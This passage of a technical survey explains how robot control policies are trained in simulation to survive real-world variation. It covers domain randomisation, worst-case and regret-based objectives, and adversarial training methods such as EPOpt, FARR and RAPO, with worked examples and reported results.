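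The campaign was small, and several settings changed at once. The successful run varied fewer parameters than the others and also used half the margin, so either difference could explain its success. Reward in simulation predicted the outcome poorly. Without noise, the successful policy scored slightly lower than the unrandomised ones. A policy trained with four parameters varied at full width from the start scored higher than all of them but never got the pendulum upright in 100 simulated attempts.

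### Setting ranges without robot trials

Most range tables still come from expert judgement. An engineer measures what is easy to measure, such as the weight of each limb, and guesses how much friction or motor strength might vary. In practice, some trials on the robot fail, and the engineer then adjusts the table and trains the policy again. In November 2026, He and Xu still described the choice of ranges as largely empirical. The method misses whatever the engineer does not think of, which may have included rolling when OpenAI's robot hand could not turn a ball.

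Automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI introduced in 2019, sets the width of each parameter's range by testing the policy rather than by guesswork. Every parameter starts at a single calibrated value. In some rollouts, the algorithm sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and draws the others at random from theirs. It moves that edge outwards if average performance there rises above an upper threshold, and back inwards if performance falls below a lower one. The policy therefore learns an easy version of the task first and faces wider variation as it improves.

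In OpenAI's Rubik's Cube project, a conventional solving program chose the face turns, and the policy had to carry them out with the robot hand without dropping the cube. Sensors built into the cube reported the angle of each face. OpenAI reported success rates of 60 per cent for scrambles that take 15 face turns to undo and 20 per cent for the hardest, which take 26. If every turn were equally likely to fail, these figures would correspond to a success rate of 94 to 97 per cent per turn.

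Automatic widening uses no real data after the initial calibration, so it cannot identify the real system's parameter values. A range grows in whichever direction the policy can handle. The friction range may stop short of the true value because slippery floors are hard, while another range grows far past any value a real machine could have. Testing at the edges of the ranges also takes computing time. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) notes that methods of this kind need considerably more simulated interaction than ordinary randomisation.

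That paper's own method, DORAEMON, treats the whole distribution as the thing to optimise. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and DORAEMON looks for the most spread-out distribution on which the policy still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{\rho}\;\text{entropy}(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\xi\sim\rho}(\text{success})\ge\alpha$$

The designer picks the success rate $\alpha$. The algorithm changes the distribution in small steps and estimates the effect of each step by reweighting existing rollouts. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* explains that high variability is crucial, but that too much leads to overly conservative policies. The success-rate constraint is meant to stop the widening before that point. Like automatic domain randomisation, the method uses no real data and cannot distinguish realistic environments from impossible ones.

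Separate ranges also cannot exclude only the infeasible combinations of parameters. A robot may manage a heavy load with strong motors, or a light load with weak motors, but not a heavy load with weak motors. To exclude that last combination, a designer has to narrow one of the ranges and lose some feasible cases as well. A flow-based distribution can exclude it alone. It uses a normalising flow, a neural network that turns simple random noise into samples through a chain of reversible steps. Training rewards the flow for producing environments where the policy does well and for keeping its samples diverse. This method also needs no robot data. But if the real robot has weak motors and a heavy load, the flow may have removed the environment that matches it.

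Language models can also propose the ranges. In DrEureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, a language model first writes the reward function, and a policy trains on it. The system then varies one simulator parameter at a time to find the values at which this policy still works, and the language model uses the results to propose ranges. The system trains policies fully on several of these proposals, then compares them in real trials. According to He and Xu, the resulting designs matched human ones, and a four-legged robot learned to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no hand-tuned baseline. They consider it an open question whether the approach extends to safety-critical choices. The language model supplies general knowledge of how slippery floors are or how much motors vary, but it has no information about the condition of a particular robot, such as a worn left knee.

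### Fitting ranges to the real system

SimOpt, which Chebotar and colleagues introduced in 2019, alternates between simulator and robot. It trains a policy on the current distribution, runs that policy on the robot a few times, and runs it in simulation under many draws of $\xi$. Then it shifts the distribution towards the draws that best reproduce the recorded motion:

$$\min_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\left[D(\tau_\xi,\tau_{\text{real}})\right]$$

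Here $\tau_\xi$ and $\tau_{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real trajectories, and $D$ is the distance between them. The method limits how far $\rho$ can move in each round. Each round needs new robot trajectories but no reward measured on the robot, which helps when motion is easier to record than reward is to measure. The trajectories come from the current policy, so a robot that falls over after two steps provides little information about running. Matching motion also cannot distinguish between combinations of parameters that produce the same motion. For example, a puck with twice the mass under twice the force moves the same way if friction doubles with the weight.

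BayRn, by Muratore and colleagues, chooses the settings of the distribution, such as the ends of each range, according to the return that policies trained with them earn on the real robot. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the returns so far and picks the next settings to try, favouring those whose predicted return is high or very uncertain. Each trial takes a complete training run and several runs on the robot, so the method suits only a handful of settings. It can improve the policy without revealing the true friction or other physical parameters. For example, if unmodelled slack in the gears hurts performance, a wider range of motor delays might compensate, and BayRn could find that range without identifying the cause.

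Offline domain randomisation avoids repeated robot trials by fitting the distribution once, to a log of steps that the robot has already taken. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, describe the fit as choosing the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution $p_\phi$ so that the recorded steps become as probable as possible:

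$$\max_{\phi}\;\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\text{log}}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\left[P_\xi(s'\mid s,a)\right]$$

The formula needs no rewards, only states, actions and next states, which any policy or human operator can produce. It cannot identify parameters that had no effect during the recording. For example, if no foot slipped in a log of gentle steps, many friction values fit the log equally well.

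The fitted spread can shrink towards zero while the mean is still wrong, so the policy trains on a narrow range around the wrong value. Fickinger and colleagues therefore add an entropy bonus to DROPO, an existing method of this type. They tested it on a simulated lifting task with four unknown masses, the largest of them 167 kg. The bonus reduced the total error in the estimated masses from 6.2 kg to 1.4 kg with 20 recorded trajectories, and from 3.4 kg to 2.3 kg with 40. The modified method did worse with more data, which suggests that chance plays a large part in these figures. The test does not show whether a policy trained on the new estimates performs better.

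All fitting methods centre the distribution on the system that supplied the data. This suits a robot arm that stays bolted to one bench, but if a robot must work in both dry and wet warehouses, a distribution fitted closely to data from a dry one may exclude the conditions in a wet one.

Neither fitting parameters to data nor widening their ranges automatically can identify a parameter that nobody listed. If the robot carries a box on its shoulder that the simulator doesn't model, a fitting method will adjust the listed parameters to match the lopsided motion, perhaps by weakening the motors or shifting the centre of mass. The fitted simulator may then reproduce a slow walk well but fail to reproduce a sharp turn.

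### Bounds on the reality gap

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, study how much return a policy can lose by training on a distribution of environments instead of the real system. They define this gap as the best possible return in the real environment minus the randomised policy's return there. They model the simulator as a set of $M$ candidate environments, one of which is the real one. Each rollout runs for $T$ steps in a candidate drawn at random.

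The core of their argument is short. Suppose some policy with memory, perhaps one that first tests its surroundings and then acts accordingly, comes within $C$ of the best possible return in every candidate. Domain randomisation picks the policy with the highest average return, so its average shortfall is also at most $C$. No shortfall can be negative. The real environment, which has probability $\rho_{\text{real}}$ in training, therefore contributes at most $C$ to that average:

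$$\text{gap}\le\frac{C}{\rho_{\text{real}}}$$

With uniform draws, $\rho_{\text{real}}=1/M$ and the gap is at most $MC$. Chen and colleagues construct a policy with a small $C$ by borrowing algorithms that learn while acting in an unknown environment, and their bound on the gap grows roughly as $\sqrt{M^3T}$. A rollout four times as long can lose about twice as much in total, but only half as much per step. If every pair of candidates differs clearly in at least one state and action, the policy can identify the real one early, and the bound grows only with powers of the logarithm of $T$. Without that condition, they prove that no policy can guarantee a gap that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

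These results depend on the policy having memory. In the worst case, a policy without memory keeps losing return at the same rate for the whole rollout.

When parameters vary continuously, the probability of drawing the exact real values is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore replace $\rho_{\text{real}}$ with the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one, and assume that the policy's return changes smoothly between neighbouring environments. Doubling the width of ten parameter ranges divides the probability of drawing a close environment by 1,024 and multiplies the main term of the bound by the same factor. The bound is an upper limit rather than a prediction, but it quantifies how excessively wide ranges weaken the guarantee.

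The assumptions are demanding. The real system must belong to the simulated set, and training must find the best policy for the average, which no practical algorithm guarantees. The analysis also uses finite sets of states and actions, whereas a motor like the one on Xu and Tran's cart accepts any voltage between −10 and 10. The policy must also be able to reach any state from any other within a bounded expected time. A robot that cannot get up after a fall or a hand that drops its block violates this condition. Without the condition, the gap can grow in proportion to $T$, the worst possible rate, because a policy that learns about its environment from mistakes needs to recover from them.

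Fitting the distribution to data improves the bound by raising $\rho_{\text{real}}$. If the log is informative enough to put at least half the probability on the real candidate, the gap is at most $2C$ instead of $MC$. Fickinger and colleagues obtain their main result this way, reducing the bound by a factor of order $M$, from about $\sqrt{M^3T}$ to $\sqrt{MT}$. With 100 candidates, the bound is 100 times smaller, ignoring constants.

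*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2026) also gives conditions under which the fit converges. The real system must again be in the simulator's family, the recorded steps must be independent samples, and each must have at least some minimum probability under every distribution the fit considers. Transition probabilities must vary continuously with the parameters, which must lie within known limits. The strongest assumption is identifiability, meaning that only the true parameter values, with no spread, reproduce the real dynamics. Under these conditions, the fitted mean approaches the true values and the spread approaches zero as the log grows, so with unlimited data, domain randomisation amounts to training on a single, correct simulator.

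Relaxing the assumptions gives weaker results. If the log covers only some situations, the fit approaches the set of distributions that explain those situations equally well, and the right one can't be identified from the data. If the real system lies outside the family, Fickinger and colleagues' bound on the loss includes a term proportional to $T^2\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest difference in next-state probabilities between the fitted model and reality. With 1,000 steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, a difference of 0.001 permits a loss of 1,000, which is the maximum return. The guarantee is therefore of little use for long tasks when the simulator has a structural error.

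### Linear systems and the right width

Sharper answers exist for the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$$

The controller applies $u_t=Kx_t$, where $K$ is chosen to keep a weighted sum of squared states and actions small. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare three ways of using an estimate of the unknown $A$ and $B$ from $N$ experiments. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact. Robust control minimises the worst shortfall over a confidence region around the estimate. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over the same region, with every point equally likely.

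For large $N$, the extra cost under both domain randomisation and certainty equivalence falls at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. The bound for robust control also falls as $1/N$, but with a larger multiplier. Roughly, the multiplier for the first two methods depends on the sum of the errors in all directions, while the one for robust control depends on the error in the worst direction times the number of directions. If one of ten parameters contributes 1 unit of cost and the other nine contribute 0.1 each, the sum is 1.9, whereas ten times the worst is 10. Fujinami and colleagues have not proved that this disadvantage is unavoidable, though their experiments suggest it is.

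The ranking of the methods changes when there is little data. Certainty equivalence may then produce a controller that makes the real system unstable because its estimate is coarse, and robust control can guard against this with fewer experiments. Domain randomisation seems to fall between the two in the numerical tests, but Fujinami and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. Their proof does not establish it, since it requires even more data for domain randomisation than for certainty equivalence.

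The analysis also shows how wide the sampling distribution should be. The bound contains a term that grows with the distribution's variance, and with a fixed range this term would remain however much data were collected. With plentiful data, zero width would minimise the bound, but it would remove the protection that variation provides when data are scarce. Fujinami and colleagues therefore choose the widest distribution that preserves the optimal rate. Its width shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the number of experiments halves every range.

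Averaging is safer in this problem than in most robot tasks. An unstable linear system has infinite cost, so a controller that fails to stabilise even a small portion of the sampled systems has an infinite average cost. With the rare icy floor, the worst return was 0, so a controller could fail there and still have the highest average return.

*On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) proves that training can find the controller with the best average performance if the algorithm draws enough new systems at every update. In the paper's experiments, this also gave better and more consistent controllers than reusing one fixed sample with the same computing budget. The proof requires a starting controller that already stabilises every system in the range, and the range must be extremely narrow. When the best achievable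 cost is 2 and the matrices have size at most 1, the range can have a diameter of only about $3\times10^{-7}$. The robots described earlier trained with parameters that varied by 30 per cent or more.

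## Training for the worst simulated environments

A designer can also make the training objective more pessimistic without changing the simulator or its parameter ranges, by giving more weight to the environments where the policy does badly.

### The worst fraction of rollouts

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over a chosen worst fraction $\epsilon$ of cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_\epsilon(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\left[J(\pi,P_\xi)\mid J(\pi,P_\xi)\le q_\epsilon\right]$$

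The cut-off $q_\epsilon$ is the return that a fraction $\epsilon$ of environments fall at or below. With $\epsilon=1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\epsilon$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. For the three gaits on three equally likely floors, it gives:

| Policy | All three floors | Worst two floors | Worst floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (long strides) | 63.3 | 45 | 0 |
| B (moderate) | 68.3 | 60 | 40 |
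| C (shuffling) | 61.3 | 61 | 60 |

C is the best choice by one point under CVaR over the worst two thirds of cases. It remains the best for any fraction below about 70 per cent, above which B is better.

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, turned this objective into a training procedure. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of environment parameters from $\rho$.
2. Run the current policy for one rollout of up to 1,000 steps in each environment.
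3. Rank the 240 returns and find the cut-off for the worst fraction $\epsilon$.
4. Keep the rollouts below the cut-off, which is 24 of them if $\epsilon=0.1$, and discard the rest.
5. Update the policy on the rollouts that remain, using an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm.

Starting with a small $\epsilon$ made learning unstable, because a policy trained only on its worst rollouts has little chance to discover actions that work. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the rollouts for the first 100 iterations and only the worst ones for the next 100. The update also needs a baseline, an estimate of the expected return that each rollout is compared with. EPOpt fits the baseline to the rollouts it keeps, so the policy moves towards the better rollouts in that set. Without a baseline, performance fell quickly after the switch.

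Because each environment contributes only one rollout, the ranking reflects chance as well as model uncertainty. The worst tenth can include a rollout that stumbled by chance on an easy floor and leave out one that crossed a slippery floor by luck. Running several rollouts per environment would separate the two effects but require proportionately more simulation.

The main test used a simulated one-legged hopper with varying torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. After training, each policy ran on a grid of parameter values.

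| Training data | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Varied environments, all rollouts | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Varied environments, worst half | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Varied environments, worst tenth | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Varied environments, worst twentieth | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

A return above 2,500 roughly means the hopper kept moving without falling. By that measure, the policy trained on all rollouts fell in more than a quarter of the tests, and the one trained on the worst tenth fell in fewer than a tenth. Training on the worst tenth lowered the mean return by 5 per cent. Compared with training in one environment, varying the environments accounted for the whole gain in mean return, while selecting the worst rollouts accounted for most of the gain at the 10th percentile.

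More pessimism did not always help. Training on the worst half gave a slightly lower 10th percentile than training on everything, and training on the worst twentieth did worse than training on the worst tenth. With the worst twentieth, each update uses only 12 rollouts, which may be too few for a reliable gradient.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also fixed the torso mass during training and varied only friction, damping and inertia. The resulting policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass varied too. Varying the other three parameters evidently reproduces some of the effects that a different mass has on the motion.

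Selecting the worst rollouts cannot help with an environment that $\rho$ almost never produces. When the simulated target was such an environment, Rajeswaran and colleagues updated $\rho$ after each rollout on it, giving more weight to parameters that made the recorded motion more likely. Five rollouts were enough for a policy that stayed upright, and 11 for a good one. Ordinary training from scratch on the target would have needed more than 20,000 rollouts.

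### The worst next state

With $\epsilon=0.1$, EPOpt simulates ten rollouts for every one it learns from. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, put the pessimism into the value function instead. Their policy acts only in the nominal environment. For each recorded state and action, the simulator also computes the next state under several variants of the dynamics, and the value network learns from the worst of them. In simplified form, its training target is

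$$y=r+\gamma\min_i V(s'_i)$$

where $s'_i$ is the next state in variant $i$. Suppose a robot balancing a pole earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and three pole lengths lead to next states worth 50, 42 and 30. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. Mankowitz and colleagues also tested a "soft-robust" version that uses the average of the three values, which here gives 37.6.

Mankowitz and colleagues trained on nine simulated tasks with three variants each, and tested on three further variants not used in training. The worst-case version beat the ordinary algorithm on all nine tasks. The soft-robust version beat the ordinary algorithm on eight, but did not beat the worst-case version. Since the robust methods compute more next states per update, they also gave the ordinary algorithm three times as many episodes on two of the tasks. The extra episodes did not improve its performance,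 and sometimes reduced it.

On the same two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, both robust versions clearly beat domain randomisation over the same three variants, though domain randomisation normally uses far more. The tests also suited a pessimistic method, because the nominal environment was the smallest perturbation and the test environments lay towards the large end. In one pendulum experiment, agents trained on lengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m and were tested on 1.5 to 1.7 m. If longer pendulums are harder to swing up, the worst next state usually comes from the longest one, so training gives more weight to the variant closest to the test conditions. When Mankowitz and colleagues moved the nominal environment closer to the test set, the ordinary algorithm improved, but the worst-case version still did at least as well.

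The method also misses states that arise only after many steps under a variant, because it applies each variant for only one step from states that the policy reached under nominal dynamics. Over fifty steps, a long pole may drift into a posture that the nominal pole never reaches. The value network then has to estimate the value of that posture without having trained on what happens next.

### Environments chosen by an adversary

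Three variants, or even 240 random draws, can easily miss the worst environment. Most batches of 240 do not include the earlier one-in-a-thousand combination of low friction, weak motors and a heavy load. An adversary can search for the worst environment deliberately. Before each rollout, it chooses the parameters $\xi$, and its reward is the negative of the protagonist's return. As the protagonist learns to handle one bad environment, the adversary switches to another.

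An adversary with too much freedom will choose environments where success is impossible. Some of these are physically meaningless, such as a body with negative mass. Muratore and colleagues suggest adjusting the logarithm of the mass instead, since converting back always gives a positive number. Impossible tasks are harder to exclude because they can result from valid parameters. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose adversary puts items out of reach or permanently blocks a vital corridor. The protagonist then trains mostly on tasks it cannot complete.

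Their "Lava World" shows the effect on a small grid. A platform stands in lava, and the protagonist has 20 steps to find a hidden goal. It loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach the goal. Stepping into lava ends the rollout with a 15-point penalty, even if the goal is there. If the adversary always puts the goal in lava, the protagonist loses 20 points by searching the platform and about 15 by jumping in, so it learns to jump immediately. Domain randomisation produced the same behaviour, because most of the possible goal positions were in lava.

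Lanier and colleagues' method, Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR), restricts the worst case to environments in which some policy could reach a return of at least $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\xi\in\mathcal{F}_\lambda}J(\pi,P_\xi),\qquad \mathcal{F}_\lambda=\left\{\xi:\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',P_\xi)\ge\lambda\right\}$$

The feasible set $\mathcal{F}_\lambda$ is unknown in advance, so the adversary may pick any environment but receives a large penalty if the best achievable return there is below $\lambda$. In Lava World, with $\lambda=-10$, the penalty removed the adversary's incentive to put goals in lava, and the protagonist learned to search the platform.

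The threshold matters as much as the edges of a parameter range. In the earlier example, the best scores on the three floors are 60, 100 and 90. If a sheet of ice is added on which every gait scores 0, a threshold of 50 excludes it as infeasible, and the worst-case choice is still C. A threshold of 70 also excludes the low-friction floor, so the choice becomes A, which scores 0 on that floor.

Regret-based selection avoids a threshold. Regret is the difference between the best achievable return in an environment and the protagonist's own return, and the adversary looks for environments where it is large. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, works this way. On an impossible task every policy has zero regret, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one. If the three gaits are the only ones available, their regrets are:

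| Policy | Low friction | Nominal friction | High friction | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 38 | 28 | 38 |

Minimising the largest regret leads to B, whereas maximising the worst-case return leads to C. Regret includes a penalty for C's slowness on good floors, which the worst-case return ignores. Both choices are valid, but minimising regret does not give a designer a guaranteed minimum return. In Lava World, regret-based selection produced mostly reachable goals, but its worst return on those goals was below FARR's.

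Lanier and colleagues also tested three simulated robots at three thresholds each, with an adversary that controlled the distribution of horizontal forces on the torso. The unrestricted adversary consistently chose forces so strong that the protagonist failed to learn. FARR had good worst-case returns on feasible environments at every threshold, while domain randomisation and regret did well at only some.

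FARR requires a great deal of training because it trains a separate policy for every environment the adversary proposes, in order to estimate the best achievable return. If that policy learns poorly, a hard but feasible environment looks impossible, and the protagonist gets no practice in it. The adversary also finds new environments by random search, three per round, which is workable for two parameters but much less so for twenty.

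### Parameters that stay fixed and parameters that change

EPOpt and an adversary that acts before each rollout keep the parameters fixed until the rollout ends. Mankowitz and colleagues take the minimum over variants at every step, so the variant can change during a rollout. The resulting worst case is always at least as bad as the worst case with fixed parameters, and often worse than any single physical system could be.

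Suppose a robot loses 4 points per stride at push-off on a slippery floor, and 3 points per stride as its foot swings forward on a sticky one. Over 100 strides, it loses 400 points on the slippery floor and 300 on the sticky one. An adversary that switches between the floors within each stride makes it lose 700. A cautious gait that loses 5 points per stride on any floor would lose 500, which is better against the switching adversary but worse on either real floor.

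This extra pessimism arises even if the designer's uncertainty set contains only realistic floors. Grand-Clément shows that an opponent who sees the current state and action and can choose a new floor at every step has the same options as in the rectangular set built from those floors.

An opponent that responds to the action can also be unrealistic because it uses information that would not be available in the real environment. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a business that orders stock. Demand may depend on the current inventory, but an opponent that sets demand after seeing the order can also use the size of the order, which customers do not know.

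Parameters do sometimes change during a rollout, as when a motor warms up or a rod wears down. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, let the adversary change them, but only slowly:

$$\|\xi_{t+1}-\xi_t\|\le L$$

With $L=0$ the parameters stay fixed, and with a very large $L$ the adversary can choose them freely at each step. In the experiments, every parameter could range from 0 to 1 and $L$ was 0.001, so the adversary needed at least 1,000 steps to move a parameter across its full range.

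The best response to a slowly changing environment depends on its current parameters. If the policy receives them as input, the robust recursion still converges. In practice the parameters are usually hidden, so Zouitine and colleagues also trained one version that received the previous state and action and another that received only the current state. They could not guarantee convergence for either version.

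The comparison covers five simulated robots, with ten training runs each. The table rescales returns so that ordinary training in the nominal environment scores 0 and M2TD3, a worst-case method with no limit on how fast parameters change, scores 1.

| Method | Worst case, slow changes | Worst case, fixed parameters | Average, fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
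| M2TD3 with slow changes, current state only | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| M2TD3 with slow changes, parameters visible | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

Limiting the adversary's speed nearly tripled M2TD3's improvement over ordinary training in the first and third columns. The first column favours the limited versions because they trained against the same kind of slow adversary, but the third does not. Domain randomisation also beat unrestricted M2TD3 in both columns, so training for the unrestricted worst case sacrificed performance even where parameters did change.

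In the worst case with fixed parameters, the limited adversary brought no clear benefit. The version that received only the current state matched M2TD3 overall, but on the four-legged "Ant" it did no better than ordinary training. The version that could see the parameters scored only 0.39. Scores in this column varied widely between training runs, often as much as between methods.

### RAPO: two soft worst cases at once

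Robust adversarial policy optimisation (RAPO), by Kim and Sreenath, reweights whole environments and applies pessimism to individual steps. In both cases it replaces the hard minimum with a softer one.

For whole environments it uses Boltzmann weights. Given $K$ variants of the simulator with starting weights $\rho_k$ and scores $h_k$, the new weights are

$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\,\rho_k\,e^{-\beta h_k}$$

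where $Z$ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. Low-scoring variants gain weight, and a larger $\beta$ shifts more of it to them. Take policy B, whose returns on the three floors are 40, 85 and 80. With equal starting weights and $\beta=0.05$, the new weights are about 0.81, 0.08 and 0.11, and the weighted return falls from 68.3 to about 48. The hard minimum would give 40. Unlike EPOpt's cut-off, the weights leave every environment with some influence.

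The designer sets $\beta$ indirectly, by limiting how far the weights $w_k$ may move from their original values $\rho_k$. This distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k w_k\log(w_k/\rho_k)$, which is zero when the weights have not changed. For policy B, $\beta=0.05$ gives a divergence of about 0.47. With the same limit, A's weighted return is about 18 and C's is about 60, so C is again the best.

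One iteration of RAPO combines these weights with pessimistic value targets:

1. Run the current policy in the nominal environment and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. For each recorded state and action, compute next states in variants drawn according to the current weights, and estimate their values.
3. Use a small network, AdvNet, to predict a temperature $\eta$, which sets how strongly bad next states count at this state and action. Adjust it to meet a second KL limit, $\delta$.
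4. Combine the estimated values into one soft worst-case value, and use this in the training targets.
5. Update the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at once.
6. Score each variant by the average value of the next states it produces, and recompute the Boltzmann weights.

With $m$ next states, the soft worst-case value in step 4 is

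$$v=-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{-\eta V(s'_i)}\right)-\frac{\delta}{\eta}$$

For the pole-balancing values of 50, 42 and 30, a temperature of 0.1 puts about 70 per cent of the weight on the worst value. This corresponds to a limit of $\delta\approx0.30$ and gives a $v$ of 34.4, between the minimum of 30 and the average of 40.7.

The right temperature varies by state because the variants matter more in some states than in others. For instance, a heavy pendulum may cause failures mainly when the policy applies a large torque. Kim and Sreenath prove that an error in the predicted temperature affects the value only through the square of that error, so small errors do little harm. Their pseudocode still uses a search to correct each prediction to meet the limit.

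RAPO has the same limitation as Mankowitz and colleagues' method, because its rollouts take place only in the nominal environment and the variants act for one step at a time. The opponent can also choose again at every step, although the KL limits restrict how far it can go.

### Tests of RAPO

Kim and Sreenath compared RAPO with plain PPO, PPO with domain randomisation, EPOpt, and robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a second network disturbs the first. All methods used the same number of rollouts and network size. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, they scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque separately from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal, wider than the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, with five training runs per setting.

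Within that range, RAPO's returns stayed close to plain PPO's. Outside it, PPO's returns collapsed, domain randomisation slowed the decline, EPOpt's policies were cautious and robust adversarial reinforcement learning was unstable. RAPO lost a modest part of its return. Three other simulated robots showed similar patterns. Scaling friction above its nominal value made no difference to the motion, so the friction results are less informative than they look. The tests also changed one parameter at a time, which leaves out harmful combinations such as a heavy body with weak motors.

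Removing either AdvNet or the Boltzmann weights made the policy less robust, and removing both caused the steepest decline outside the training range. In a separate test, increasing the number of variants from 4 to 16 raised the normalised return on Walker2d from 0.65 to 0.73 and on Ant from 0.50 to 0.62. A further increase to 32 added little or nothing. The variants add computation to each update, so equal numbers of rollouts do not take equal computing time.

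In the harder test, a simulated quadrotor had to move a payload on a flexible cable along a looping path. During training, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. Testing doubled both maximums and the range of the random forces and torques. The heaviest payload, at 0.5 kg, weighed nearly twice as much as the 0.28 kg quadrotor. A run counted as a crash if the quadrotor hit the ground, tilted by more than 60 degrees or strayed more than 1 m from its target.

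| Method | Error in training conditions | Error in test conditions | Crashes in test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| Robust adversarial RL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

Kim and Sreenath report 20 episodes for the crash rates, but 12 and 16 per cent of 20 are not whole numbers, so the number of runs is unclear. If it was 20, a method with a true crash rate of 12 per cent would still have about an 8 per cent chance of finishing without a crash. RAPO's advantage over domain randomisation is therefore less certain than its advantage over plain PPO, which is well supported. Twenty runs without a crash also cannot establish that crashes are rare, since they are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent.

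The tracking errors cover only successful episodes, which leaves out the worst runs of the methods that crashed. This probably makes those methods look more accurate than they are, so RAPO's lead in accuracy may be larger than the table shows.

Training and testing both took place in simulation, and the test set known parameters to values beyond their training range. The result is good evidence about extrapolation to a heavier load on a longer cable, but it provides little evidence about effects that the simulator leaves out, such as a cable that frays or a payload that shifts inside its box. Measuring those effects would require flying a real quadrotor.

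## Training against a learned adversary

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the adversary is a second neural network that receives the robot's state at every step and applies a force to the robot's body. The adversaries described so far instead set the parameters before a rollout or put a worse next state into the value network's training targets. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues proposed the method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and Kim and Sreenath later included it among the methods they compared with RAPO.

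### A game with opposite rewards

At step $t$, the protagonist picks a motor command $a_t$ and the adversary picks an intervention $w_t$. Both see the state $s_t$, and neither knows the other's choice. The simulator applies the two together and draws the next state from $P_0(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,w_t)$. If the protagonist earns a reward $r$ for that step, the adversary earns $-r$. The two rewards always add up to zero, which is why game theorists call this a zero-sum game. With $\pi$ for the protagonist's policy and $\nu$ for the adversary's, the objective is

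$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,w_t)\right]\quad\text{with}\quad\|w_t\|\le F$$

where $F$ is the largest force the designer allows. In the older game that Morimoto and Doya took from control engineering, large disturbances cost the opponent something. Here force is free, so $F$ alone keeps the adversary in check.

The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing only its own policy. If both players may choose actions at random, the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't affect the result. But computing the equilibrium exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of available actions, so Pinto and colleagues only try to approach it by letting both players learn.

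The game is a special case of the worst-case objective. Once the adversary's policy is fixed, the protagonist simply faces another transition model:

$$P_\nu(s'\mid s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\nu(s)}\left[P_0(s'\mid s,a,w)\right]$$

Each policy the adversary could adopt defines a transition model, and the uncertainty set contains all of these models. Since the adversary chooses freely in each state, the set is rectangular across states. This makes the game more pessimistic, because it allows cases such as a floor that changes from slippery to sticky within a stride.

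Pinto and colleagues present their method as similar to CVaR training. EPOpt finds bad rollouts by drawing many and discarding the good ones, whereas an adversary produces bad ones directly. A larger force $F$ corresponds to a smaller worst fraction of environments, but the analogy is loose because no formula links the two.

### When a force can stand in for a modelling error

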